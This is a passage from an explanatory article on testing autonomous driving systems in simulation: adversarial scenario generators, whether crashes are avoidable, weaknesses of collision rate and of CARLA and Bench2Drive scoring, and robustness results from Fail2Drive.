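Which gaps count as avoidable depends on the assumptions. If the system reacted instantly, the 6-metre gap would require braking at only 5.3 m/s² and would become avoidable. If the other car braked at 8 m/s² straight after cutting in, a collision would be unavoidable even with the 15-metre gap, because the ego vehicle would have to brake at about 14 m/s². The result also depends on when the scenario is taken to begin. A driver who noticed the other car drifting towards the lane and eased off early might never have been 6 metres behind it. Anyone who calls a scenario avoidable should therefore state the delay, the braking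 limit, what the other car does next and when the scenario begins.

TTC alone doesn't determine whether a collision is avoidable either, because the braking needed for a given TTC and delay is proportional to the closing speed. With a TTC of 1.9 seconds, a closing speed of 16 m/s requires braking at about 5.8 m/s², twice as much as at 8 m/s.

### How a program makes traffic more dangerous

The simplest method is to sample. The tester chooses the parameters of the cut-in, such as the gap, the other car's speed and the weather, gives each a range and runs combinations from a regular grid or at random. Sampling doesn't optimise anything, so the tester ranks the runs afterwards, for example by the lowest TTC. The ranges keep the traffic plausible, but there can still be too many combinations to run. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million combinations, which would take about 25 years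 at 13 minutes per run. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer runs because it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next run.

An evolutionary search starts with a few dozen random scenarios, runs them and scores each one, often by how close the ego vehicle came to another road user. It keeps those with the best scores, mixes their settings, changes a few values at random and runs the new generation. Over many rounds, the gap in the cut-in example would shrink and the other car would slow down. Some versions score scenarios on several goals at once, such as a short distance and a broken traffic rule. Limits on each setting keep the scenarios plausible, and the program can discard impossible ones, such as two cars starting in the same place.

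Both methods treat the simulator as a black box that returns a score but no information about how to improve it. Gradient-based methods calculate which changes would improve the score. KING, a 2022 method named after "kinematics gradients", starts with ordinary traffic and describes each car's motion with a simplified formula. It uses the formula to calculate how the distance to the ego vehicle would change if another car steered or accelerated slightly differently at each moment. It then adjusts the other cars' paths to reduce the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest car, and repeats the calculation. The formula rules out sideways jumps, and penalties discourage the other cars from leaving the road or hitting each other.

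If the other car follows a path optimised in advance, it may miss the ego vehicle when the ego vehicle does something unexpected. With reinforcement learning, the other car is an adversary that observes the ego vehicle and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is usually high for a collision or a near miss. Unless the reward includes other terms or the adversary's actions are limited, training doesn't encourage it to drive like a person, and it can earn a high reward by ramming the ego vehicle.

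Diffusion models first learn what normal traffic looks like. They then generate scenarios by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until realistic paths remain. At each step, the program can nudge the paths towards danger, for example by favouring a small gap, while the learned model pulls them back towards ordinary driving. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, which steers a diffusion model with reconstructions of real crashes. A vision-language model picks a plausible conflict in a recorded scene. The program then retrieves a similar real crash and steers the new paths towards the relative movements and braking times in that crash.

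Language models can also write the scenario. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues present SCENGE, which begins with a harmless description, such as a car driving round a corner. A language model draws on a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 crash types to invent one road user who breaks a rule, and the program turns the description into code for CARLA. In a second stage, SCENGE adds ten background cars and adjusts the paths of the four that matter most. The adjustment favours paths that bring these cars close to the ego vehicle and block its view of the rule-breaker, and penalises jerky movement.

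The smoothness penalty prevents physically impossible vehicle motion, but neither it nor the limits in most of the other methods guarantee that the ego vehicle can avoid a crash. For example, a perfectly smooth cut-in at 6 metres still causes a collision.

### SafeBench and the habit of counting crashes

Much of this work reports results on SafeBench, a test platform built on CARLA. Before Xu, Ding and colleagues introduced *SafeBench* in 2022, researchers tested their generators on different simulators and driving systems, so nobody could say which generator was better. SafeBench provided eight situations from NHTSA's list, ten routes for each, and four generators to compare. The generators used a policy gradient (a form of reinforcement learning), Bayesian optimisation, grid search and particle-swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate scenarios moves towards the best ones found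 so far.

These generators produced 3,140 scenarios. The team ran four simple driving systems on all of them and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four crashed. On those scenarios, the four systems had collision rates between 60.3% and 82.9%.

The way the scenarios were selected explains a good part of these high collision rates. At least two of the four driving systems had to crash in every selected scenario, so the average collision rate on repeating the test should be at least about 50%. The selection rule also didn't require crashes to be avoidable. A cut-in at 6 metres would make all four systems crash and so be selected, while a subtle scenario in which only one crashed would be discarded.

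What a crash shows also depends on the information the driving system receives. In the basic version of SafeBench, the system receives four numbers: its distance to the next point on the route, its speed, how fast it is turning, and whether there is a vehicle in front. It gets no information about a car approaching from the side. A crash with such a car may be physically avoidable and still show only that the system had too little information about its surroundings.

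### Generators that leave a way out

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an adversary to look for physically solvable situations that the driving system fails to solve. At every step, the adversary gets two scores. One is a small neural network's estimate of how likely the ego vehicle is to crash, which the adversary tries to raise. The other is a physical score calculated from the gap, the speeds and the strongest possible braking, with an allowance for swerving. This score falls below zero when no combination of braking and steering would prevent a collision.

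If the physical score is below a set threshold, or about to fall below it, the training pushes the adversary to give the ego vehicle more room. Otherwise, it pushes the adversary to create more risk. Applying the rule at each step prevents the adversary from making up for a few impossible moments with a long stretch of harmless driving. The threshold also changes during training so that the adversary doesn't settle on one extreme manoeuvre.

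On SafeBench's eight situations, ScenePilot caused a collision in 89.3% of runs, against 83.1% for ChatScene, the best earlier method in the comparison. In the red-light situation, the collision rate was 37% with only the risk part of ScenePilot's design, 75% with only the physical part and 93% with both.

However, the 89.3% comes from drivers that sense only the four numbers. Ruan and colleagues also generated 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's built-in autopilot and replayed them with other systems:

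| Driving system | Collisions with KING's scenarios | Collisions with ScenePilot's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA Autopilot | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV (learned, with privileged information) | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser (learned, camera and lidar) | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent (rule-based) | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 (four numbers) | 20% | 57% |
| SAC (four numbers) | 60% | 79% |
| PPO (four numbers) | 96% | 88% |

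ScenePilot still does better than KING in most rows, but the differences between drivers are much larger than the difference between the generators. A headline collision rate therefore reflects the driver at least as much as the scenarios. The result for TransFuser is probably the more useful one, because it crashed in 16% of scenarios that were designed to be solvable, which gives engineers something to investigate.

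ScenePilot's physical score assumes a driver who reacts instantly, so some crashes count as avoidable even though no system with a half-second delay could prevent them. That assumption is appropriate for finding the limits of physics, but it makes the score a little unfair as a test of a real car.

SaFeR handles plausibility and avoidability separately. A model trained on recorded traffic predicts which of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate a driver is likely to choose next, and SaFeR limits the adversary to the 20 most likely. A second network, trained on 300,000 simulated interactions, predicts whether a good driver could still avoid a collision. SaFeR picks the option that brings the two cars closest together, unless the second network predicts that this would leave the ego vehicle with no escape. In that case, it picks the option that does most to restore an escape.

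The adversary caused collisions in 20.3% of scenes when limited to the ten likeliest actions, and in 76.1% when limited to the 20 likeliest. Allowing 50 raised the rate only to 79.4%, but the adversary's speeds then differed about three times as much from those in real traffic.

### Calculating the hardest case that is still safe

In critical configuration testing, Li and colleagues calculate the cars' starting positions rather than searching for crashes. They choose positions that leave as little room for error as possible while still giving every driver a safe option.

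For a crossing where the ego vehicle must give way, the team first measures how much distance the driving system needs to stop from each speed and how quickly it accelerates. They place the ego vehicle at the last point from which it can still stop before the crossing, so waiting is always safe. Then they calculate how far away the other car must be for the ego vehicle to go first safely. If the ego vehicle needs 5 seconds to clear the crossing and the speed limit is 10 m/s, the other car must be at least 50 metres away. At 45 metres the system should wait, and at 55 metres it may wait or go first. They also calculate how much room the ego vehicle needs beyond the crossing to stop behind a stationary car. The tests cover distances around these critical values.

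The driving system under test also controls the other moving car. If the two collide, at least one copy of the system has made a mistake, since there is no separately programmed car that could have caused the collision.

The team tested four end-to-end systems, InterFuser, TransFuser, MILE and LMDrive, running each configuration five times. The systems crashed relatively rarely when merging. When the task was to change lanes, three of the four never did, even with plenty of room, and the fourth, InterFuser, crashed in 119 of 730 tests (16.3%). At crossings with a yield sign, all four failed far more often than they succeeded. All but LMDrive usually failed by entering the crossing while the other car was in it. LMDrive often turned right instead of going straight, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.

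These systems have top speeds of only 14 to 23 km/h, so the results don't show what they would do in faster traffic. The method also bases each test on the system's own measured stopping distance, so a system that brakes late is given more room to stop. This is a sensible way to test whether a system stays within its own limits, but a separate test has to establish whether those limits are good enough.

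The same four systems had already been through Leaderboard-style tests. Li and colleagues count only five of the ten Leaderboard scenario types as avoidable by construction. The other five involve people who break the rules or traffic lights that malfunction, and whether the ego vehicle can avoid a crash in them depends on the details. InterFuser, TransFuser and LMDrive had no merging crashes in the Leaderboard tests, but all four systems had some in critical configuration testing.

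But the calculated tests also missed some faults. At traffic lights, InterFuser and MILE did well by driving on whatever the colour of the light. The test covered only lights that had just turned yellow, when going ahead was often right. Showing that a system ignores red lights requires an ordinary drive that includes them.

### What is wrong with collision rate as a measure

A scenario generator that never causes a crash is of little use, and a higher collision rate means fewer wasted simulations. Researchers also like the collision rate because it is easy to compute and compare. However, a generator can also raise it by making crashes unavoidable or traffic unrealistic.

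The clearest evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who ran each scenario twice, first with an ego vehicle that repeated its recorded drive without reacting, and then with a learned planner that could respond. They measured the collision rate in the first run and the share of scenarios the planner got through in the second.

| Generator, on Waymo's recorded scenes | Collisions without reaction | Solved by the planner |
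|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT (an earlier method) | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the avoidability check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

Ranking these methods by collision rate would reverse their order of usefulness for testing a planner. With the avoidability check, SaFeR produced 66 fewer collisions per thousand scenes but 338 more scenes that the planner could solve.

The share solved also has a weakness, because it depends on one planner. When that planner crashes, the scenario may be impossible or the planner may have driven badly, and the share solved doesn't show which. The same planner also supplied some of the training data for SaFeR's avoidability network, which may inflate SaFeR's result. A generator could also reach 100% by producing only easy scenes. Neither column counts the most valuable scenarios, which are those that one system fails and another solves.

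Liu and colleagues report that SCENGE's collision rate was 31.96% higher on average than that of earlier methods. This is a difference in percentage points, between 82.0% for SCENGE and an average of 50.0% for five earlier methods. The size of the lead depends on which method SCENGE is compared with. Four of the five were between 40% and 50%, but the best, ChatScene, reached 75.1%, which is 6.9 points below SCENGE.

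Even that lead is hard to interpret, because ChatScene's result differs by 8 points between the two papers, more than either new method's lead over it. In the ScenePilot experiments, ChatScene reached 83.1% on the same eight situations with the same three types of driver. SCENGE also had a far smaller effect on LMDrive, which drives with cameras and lidar. LMDrive's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 87.7 out of 100 on harmless routes to 80.4 in SCENGE's scenarios.

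SCENGE doesn't explicitly check whether a crash is avoidable. In one example, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction while one background car blocks the view and another occupies the next lane. Liu and colleagues write approvingly that these interactions "prevent the ego vehicle from executing a safe evasive action". If no safe action was possible, the test can't distinguish a good driver from a bad one. It is an excellent test if the tested car could have avoided the crash by slowing down as it approached the blocked view, but the collision rate doesn't show whether it could have.

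### How realistic the scenarios are

Few researchers have compared synthetic crashes with real ones. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song and colleagues compared 1,049 simulated crashes from DeepScenario, a public dataset, with 282 real collisions that companies reported to California, all involving vehicles that were driving themselves at the time. They looked at weather, light, road surface, road conditions and type of collision.

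The proportions differed a lot. It was raining in 49% of the simulated crashes and 5% of the real ones. Pedestrians were involved in 10% of the simulated crashes and 0.4% of the real ones. Rear-end collisions made up 41% of the simulated crashes and 63% of the real ones. Much of the difference comes from how people set up the tests. DeepScenario used sun and rain about equally often, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their driving was in the rain. Simulated tests should also include rare pedestrian crashes more often than they occur on real roads, so a mismatch in proportions isn't necessarily a fault.

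Individual crashes looked more alike. The simulated crashes had 24 distinct combinations of the five attributes, and 17 of these also appeared in the California data. The comparison is coarse, though. It leaves out speeds, gaps and manoeuvres, and it treats a robotaxi that is hit from behind the same as one that hits the car ahead. Our 6-metre and 15-metre cut-ins would count as identical if both ended in a rear-end crash on a dry, sunny day.

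Peng and colleagues instead looked at how vehicles moved before the crash. In real crashes, drivers usually notice the danger and brake, increasingly hard as the impact approaches. In scenarios from two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other cars mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, with little sign of an emergency response. That is a serious flaw in a test, because a driving system may reasonably expect a person who sees a crash coming to brake. CrashSim's scenarios were closer to real crashes in the timing and strength of braking, and in the mix of crash types. The mix was closer partly because CrashSim uses NHTSA's statistics to help choose the conflicts.

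Other researchers ask people to rate the scenarios. Liu and colleagues showed 40 videos of SCENGE's scenarios to 30 licensed drivers, who gave them an average of 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.9 for risk. The drivers apparently saw no scenarios from other generators and no real crashes for comparison, so the 4.8 is hard to interpret. Viewers can judge whether a scooter might really speed up at a junction, but they will struggle to see whether the car needed to brake at 3 m/s² or 16 m/s².

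The same team restaged two situations on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, 15 times each and at reduced speed. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 of 15 runs, and didn't change course for a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. Two situations are too few to validate the hundreds that SCENGE generated, but the results show that this kind of scenario can cause failures outside the simulator too.

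Training a driver on dangerous scenarios tests more directly whether the crashes are avoidable. Ruan and colleagues took a simple driver that crashed in 85.4% of a set of dangerous scenes and trained it further on ScenePilot's scenarios from other routes. Afterwards it crashed in 7.2%. Its overall score, which includes how much of the route it completes and how long it takes, also rose, which suggests it didn't avoid crashes just by driving slowly. Most of the original crashes must therefore have been avoidable.

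A tester can apply the same reasoning to a single crash without training anything. Using the logs, the tester can rerun the scenario with a reference driver that has privileged information, a realistic delay and ordinary brakes. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the tester can send the case to the engineers. If it doesn't, the tester can move the other car back a metre and rerun the scenario, repeating this until the reference driver avoids the crash.

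## Scoring a run and reading a benchmark result

A simulated run leaves a log of positions, speeds and collisions, and the tester must decide what in it counts as good driving. In the test with the pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the tester first checks whether the car hit the pedestrian. If it did, the speed at impact also matters, because a collision at 3 km/h does far less harm than one at 20 km/h.

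If the car avoided a collision, its smallest distance from the obstacle shows how close it came. That distance means little without the speed, because passing a pedestrian one metre away is normal at walking pace but alarming at 50 km/h. Time to collision (TTC) accounts for speed, so it makes sense to report the lowest TTC of a run alongside the smallest distance.

A car that never moves will hit no pedestrians, so testers also record route completion, the share of the planned distance that the car covered. They log traffic violations, such as running red lights, and sometimes comfort, which usually means limits on acceleration and on how abruptly it changes. An engineer looking for faults should keep these numbers separate. A benchmark has to rank systems, so its designers combine several of them into one score, which loses some information.

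### CARLA's driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give the current formula. The driving score for route i is the product of two numbers:

DSᵢ = Rᵢ · Pᵢ

Rᵢ is the percentage of the route that the car completed. Pᵢ is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction:

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The benchmark's overall score is the mean over all routes. In earlier versions, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction had a factor pⱼ and Pᵢ was instead the product of all the factors, so a second collision with a vehicle cut the score by another 40%.

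| Infraction | Coefficient c (2.1) | Full route with one infraction (2.1) | Factor p (2.0) | Full route with one infraction (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 62.5 | 0.65 | 65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 | 0.70 | 70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71.4 | 0.70 | 70 |
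| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 | 0.80 | 80 |

Both versions also penalise a car for taking more than four minutes to get past a blocked situation or for driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic. Distance driven off the road doesn't count towards the score. The run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 seconds. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* use the same multiplication as version 2.0 but have no penalties for failing to yield to emergency vehicles, taking too long to pass a blocked situation or driving too slowly.

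Under the original coefficients, a car that completes its route but hits another vehicle on the way scores 100 × 0.60 = 60. A car that drives faultlessly for 60% of the route and then stops for good scores 60 × 1 = 60. The scores are identical, even though the first car has a problem that could injure someone and the second is stuck. Under version 2.1, the stuck car scores 1.2 points higher.

In a more extreme case, a car that completes every route but hits one pedestrian on each would have a driving score of 50 in either version. UniAD, one of the best-known early end-to-end models, scores lower than that on the public leaderboard of *Bench2Drive*, at 45.81. The penalty also depends only on the type of collision, so a scrape while parking lowers the score as much as a crash at full speed. Anyone who publishes a driving score should therefore report collisions separately, by type and preferably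 with impact speeds.

The formula changed in March 2025 because teams had found a way to exploit it. According to CARLA, a car could score higher by ending its run early than by continuing and risking more penalties. For example, if a car hits another vehicle after every tenth of its route, its score under the old formula peaks at 12, just before the second collision, and falls to about 1 by the end of the route, after nine collisions. Under the new formula, the car would have 11.8 points at that point and 13.7 at the end, so it would score higher by finishing the route.

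Stopping early can still raise the score, as the 1.2-point difference above shows, but the gain is now small. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions. The older formula still matters because Bench2Drive derives from Leaderboard 2.0.

Success rate is stricter than driving score. On Bench2Drive, a route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100, as *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) explains. A drive with a crash therefore gets no partial credit, but rolling through a stop sign counts as the same failure as hitting a pedestrian.

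### When the scoring code distorts the result

Bench2Drive also publishes a comfort score, adapted from an earlier benchmark called nuPlan. The code cuts a run into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits throughout, so a segment in which the car doesn't move counts as comfortable.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the comfort score measures little besides whether the car is standing still. The code assumes ten log entries per second, but CARLA writes twenty, which doubles the calculated jerk. It also compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which differ by a factor of about 57. As a result, segments in which the car was driving almost always failed.

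Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time the model stood still. UniAD and VAD, another early end-to-end model, had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and each stood still for nearly half the time. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the most "comfortable" model completed only 7% of its routes successfully. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues propose scoring comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, which reduces the correlation with standing still to 0.06.

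They also found a problem that affects the driving score. Many models output a planned path, and Bench2Drive's default controller converts it into steering. But under certain conditions the controller steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's path. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames.

The team switched this behaviour off and reran two models on a ten-route subset of the benchmark. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. For comparison, a baseline that ignored all sensors, moved at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point scored 48.6. Ten routes are a small sample, and only two of the eight models used the default controller. Still, scores in the 40s and 50s on those routes are very weak evidence of a model's ability to drive, because the baseline came within five points of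 both VAD and UniAD's original score, and these are two of the field's most cited models.

### Bench2Drive and its leading scores

Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long. They cover 44 types of dangerous event, with five routes for each type, and the types are grouped into five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Short routes make it easier to see what went wrong, and they avoid the very low scores that a few collisions can produce on a long route. On a 12-kilometre route with 100 events, a car that handled 95 of them perfectly and hit a vehicle in each of the other five would score about 8 under the old formula.

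TransFuser v6 brought the biggest recent jump in benchmark scores. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduced the model to address a mismatch in how such models learn. They learn from sensor data to imitate an expert, a program that drives through CARLA with privileged information. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian whom the model's cameras can't see, the model can't learn why the car braked.

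The team restricted the expert to what the cameras could see, made it brake earlier near hazards and slowed it down at night and in heavy rain. They also changed how the model received its route. In controlled experiments starting from the older TransFuser++, these changes raised the Bench2Drive driving score from 83.6 to 89.3. With more training data, more sensors and a larger network, TransFuser v6 reached 95.2.

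Several newer systems have since scored higher. The leading published results on the benchmark's established route set, version 0.0.3, and two privileged experts for comparison, look like this:

| System | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT with the ROSE-Drive runtime | 97.71 | 92.73% |
| BridgeGuard | 96.76 ± 0.15 | 89.78% |
| MOVER | 96.52 ± 0.65 | 90.00% (one seed) |
| BridgeDrive, trained on LEAD data | 96.34 ± 0.55 | 89.25% |
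| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 ± 0.3 | 86.8% |
| AgentMoT | 94.48 | 85.45% |
| PDM-Lite (privileged expert) | 97.0 | 92.3% |
| LEAD expert (privileged) | 96.8 | 96.6% |

The public leaderboard is well behind these papers, with a top entry of 89.07. Papers can also be out of date. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) announced a new state of the art at 90.58, but its main comparison table leaves out TransFuser v6.

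The top driving scores are now so close that success rate is more informative. TransFuser v6 is less than two points behind the LEAD expert on driving score but almost ten points behind on success rate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this difference to infractions near the end of short routes, which they say lower the score only slightly because the car has already covered most of the distance. That is true if the car gets stuck there, but a collision penalty applies to the whole route's score, whenever the collision happens.

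Partial credit is a simpler explanation. TransFuser v6 failed on 13.2% of routes (about 29 of 220) and lost 4.8 points overall. Its failed routes must therefore have averaged about 64 points, which is about the score for a completed route with one collision.

The highest score also needs some context. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, describe a runtime that combines a fixed driving model with hand-built skills, such as passing an obstacle. On its own, AutoMoT, the driving model in that row, scored 89.68. The team used coding agents to revise the skills on the basis of records from benchmark runs, including Bench2Drive's, so the 97.71 doesn't come from an untouched test. (It amounts to 204 successful routes, one more than PDM-Lite's 203.)

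The team did hold out another benchmark, Longest6, while revising the runtime. It has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres each. The latest stage of the runtime scored 52 on it with AutoMoT, while TransFuser v6 scored 62, so the order of the two systems reverses on these longer routes. The set-ups seem comparable, because a third model, SimLingo, scored 22 in both papers.

Even a new set of routes can change how systems rank. Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive keeps the same 44 event types but changes the routes. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, AutoMoT alone dropped from 89.7 to 84.3, while SimLingo rose from 85.1 to 86.6 and overtook it. *AgentMoT* (2026) reports a smaller drop for its own system, from 94.48 to 92.33. Readers therefore need the version number to compare Bench2Drive scores.

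Many of the differences in the table are also too small to mean much. *MOVER* (2026) acknowledges this more openly than most papers. Its method beat a comparable version of the same planner in all three pairings, one per training seed, by an average of 0.60 points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 1.67, and the paper doesn't claim a safety improvement. *BridgeGuard* (2026) is 0.42 points ahead of BridgeDrive, which is less than BridgeDrive's own spread of 0.55.

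Training data seems to matter more than these refinements. BridgeDrive's score on the public leaderboard is 86.87, and it scores 96.34 after training on the LEAD data. In BridgeGuard's comparison, the gaps between methods also shrink when they all train on this data. A high score may therefore depend more on the expert that produced the examples than on the model's design.

### How much a model can do from memory

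Bench2Drive's official training set covers the same 44 event types and 12 towns as the test, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The routes differ, but a model can learn to change lanes at every row of cones in CARLA and pass the test without learning to recognize blocked roads in general.

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tests how well a planner can drive from memory alone. It replaces the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot, which includes the road layout but not the current traffic. The test uses NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real drives in which the planner produces a single four-second path for each scene. NAVSIM's score penalises leaving the drivable area and collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault, and also includes time to collision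 (TTC), progress and comfort.

DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras, 91.1 with memories instead of cameras, and 72.9 with neither. The planner with memories even stopped at some red lights it couldn't detect. In most of those cases, the car was already braking when the four seconds began, and its memories indicated a crossing ahead. It also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense.

The same trick lowered scores much more on Bench2Drive, which is closed-loop and has longer drives. So Bench2Drive does require a model to react to current traffic, but it doesn't show whether the model would react properly to something that wasn't in its training data.

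Nguyen and colleagues tested TransFuser v6 on 20 long routes in CARLA's Town 13, once after training that included the town and once after training that excluded it. A version of the driving score that adjusts penalties for distance was 14.65 with the town in training and 4.04 without it. Both scores are low because each route has roughly 100 events, but the model clearly did much worse in a town it hadn't seen.

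### Fail2Drive

An unfamiliar town changes many things at once, including the road widths, junctions and buildings, so a drop in score doesn't show which change caused it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) addresses this with 100 pairs of routes in Town 13, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, or in some cases no special event, and the other introduces a change that models haven't encountered in training.

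The changes come from 17 new scenario classes in four groups:

- In robustness scenarios, the car should ignore something irrelevant, such as a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.
- In visual scenarios that call for steering, the car has to get round an unfamiliar obstacle or a car parked at an odd angle.
- In visual scenarios that call for braking, an animal might cross in place of a pedestrian, or the car ahead might brake without brake lights.
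- In behavioural scenarios, the car has to do something that standard CARLA data rarely shows, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

The team ran seven learned models and a rule-based expert, with three evaluation seeds each. *AutoAgent0* later added results for TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive, also averaged over three repetitions. The scores here are for the models driving without a runtime enforcer.

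| Model | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (privileged) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert (privileged) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |
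| TransFuser v6 (later) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| BridgeDrive (later) | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |

Gerstenecker and colleagues report an average drop in success rate of 22.8% for the seven learned models. This is a relative drop; the average success rate fell 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

The most striking failures came from a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall had a large picture of a road printed on it. The car was supposed to stop and wait until the simulator removed the wall after 60 seconds. The four strongest of the original models drove the same stretch almost perfectly without the wall, but all four scored zero with it. SimLingo, which relies on one front camera, planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a car in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, even though it has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless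 of what is printed on it.

Poor perception can't explain all of this, because PlanT 2.0 drives on privileged information and doesn't use cameras. It scored 100 on the standard construction sites, but 0 when the team removed the cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. Both models had apparently learned to react to one familiar part of the construction site rather than to the obstruction itself.

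In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo hit them in 87% of runs. It slowed down somewhat, but the descriptions it generated often mentioned a car or a cyclist that wasn't there.

The models did much better when they only had to brake for something that looked different. For the four strongest models, the combined measure of driving score and success rate fell by 7.2% on average in these scenarios, compared with 53.6% in the behavioural ones. The models were more likely to brake for animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than for pigs or crocodiles. Most ignored irrelevant objects, although PlanT 2.0 swerved round a mailbox that wasn't in its path.

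### What the pairs isolate

If a model yields to a pedestrian but hits a deer at the same spot in the same traffic, the difference must come from the deer or from the simulator's variation between runs, not from the junction or the town. The team used many pairs and three seeds because of that variation.

The comparison is harder to interpret where the standard route has no event. The wall scenario is compared with an empty road, so the drop from about 100 to 0 reflects both the presence of an obstacle and its unfamiliarity. The same applies to the blocked road and to the pedestrians walking in the lane. Some of the 53.6% drop in behavioural scenarios is probably due to the harder task. Testing a familiar obstacle in the same place would have separated the two effects, but standard CARLA has no scenario in which the whole road is blocked.

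The rule-based expert serves as a reference driver for the benchmark. It succeeded in 95.3% of runs on the changed routes, or about 286 out of 300. A route it completes without an infraction must be solvable, so unavoidable crashes can't explain the learned models' failures on those routes. Its drop of 1.8% also shows that the changed routes aren't much harder for a driver that knows where everything is.

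However, the expert's developers extended it specifically to handle the new scenarios, and it uses privileged information. Its success therefore doesn't prove that a car with one front camera could recognise a printed wall in time. Limited sensing is a weaker explanation for TransFuser++'s collisions, since obstacles it hit were clearly visible in its lidar data.

The newer models fail less often overall, but TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive still lose 24% and 21% of their success rate on the changed routes, about the same as the older models' average. The gap looks even larger when measured in failures. TransFuser++ failed on 21.5% of the standard routes and 38.9% of the changed ones, less than twice the rate, while BridgeDrive failed on 5% and 25%, five times the rate. Someone who saw only BridgeDrive's results on standard routes would badly underestimate how often it fails in new situations.

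Relative changes are unreliable when a model starts from a very low score. UniAD's score rose by 84% in the visual scenarios that call for steering, but only from about 7 points to 13.

Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or objects, but they allow general pretraining on other data. The benchmark will stay useful only if developers also avoid tuning their systems to it by other means. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used Fail2Drive records for the third round of revisions to ROSE-Drive. They also tested the system before those revisions, and that earlier result is a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar situations. These tests all run in the CARLA simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the scores carry over to real roads.

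### Five checks on a published score

A reader can go through the following steps with any benchmark result. TransFuser v6's 95.2 on Bench2Drive serves as the example.

1. Compare the training data with the test. TransFuser v6 trained in the test towns, so the 95.2 describes driving in familiar places. Its 70.7% success rate on Fail2Drive's changed routes is a better indication of what happens elsewhere.
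2. Check what the system received while it was driving. TransFuser v6 used cameras, lidar and radar, and only its expert had privileged information. PlanT 2.0's 92.4 on the same benchmark isn't comparable, because that model gets object positions from the simulator.
3. Find out how many runs there were and what changed between them. Nguyen and colleagues trained three copies of the model and evaluated each once, so their spread includes both luck in training and variation in the simulator. Three evaluations of a single copy, as in Fail2Drive, leave out the luck in training.
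4. Compare the lead over other systems with the spread. TransFuser v6's spread is 0.3 points, so its lead of about eight over HiP-AD, the previous best, is real. A rival that reached 95.5 in a single run would not have shown that it was better.
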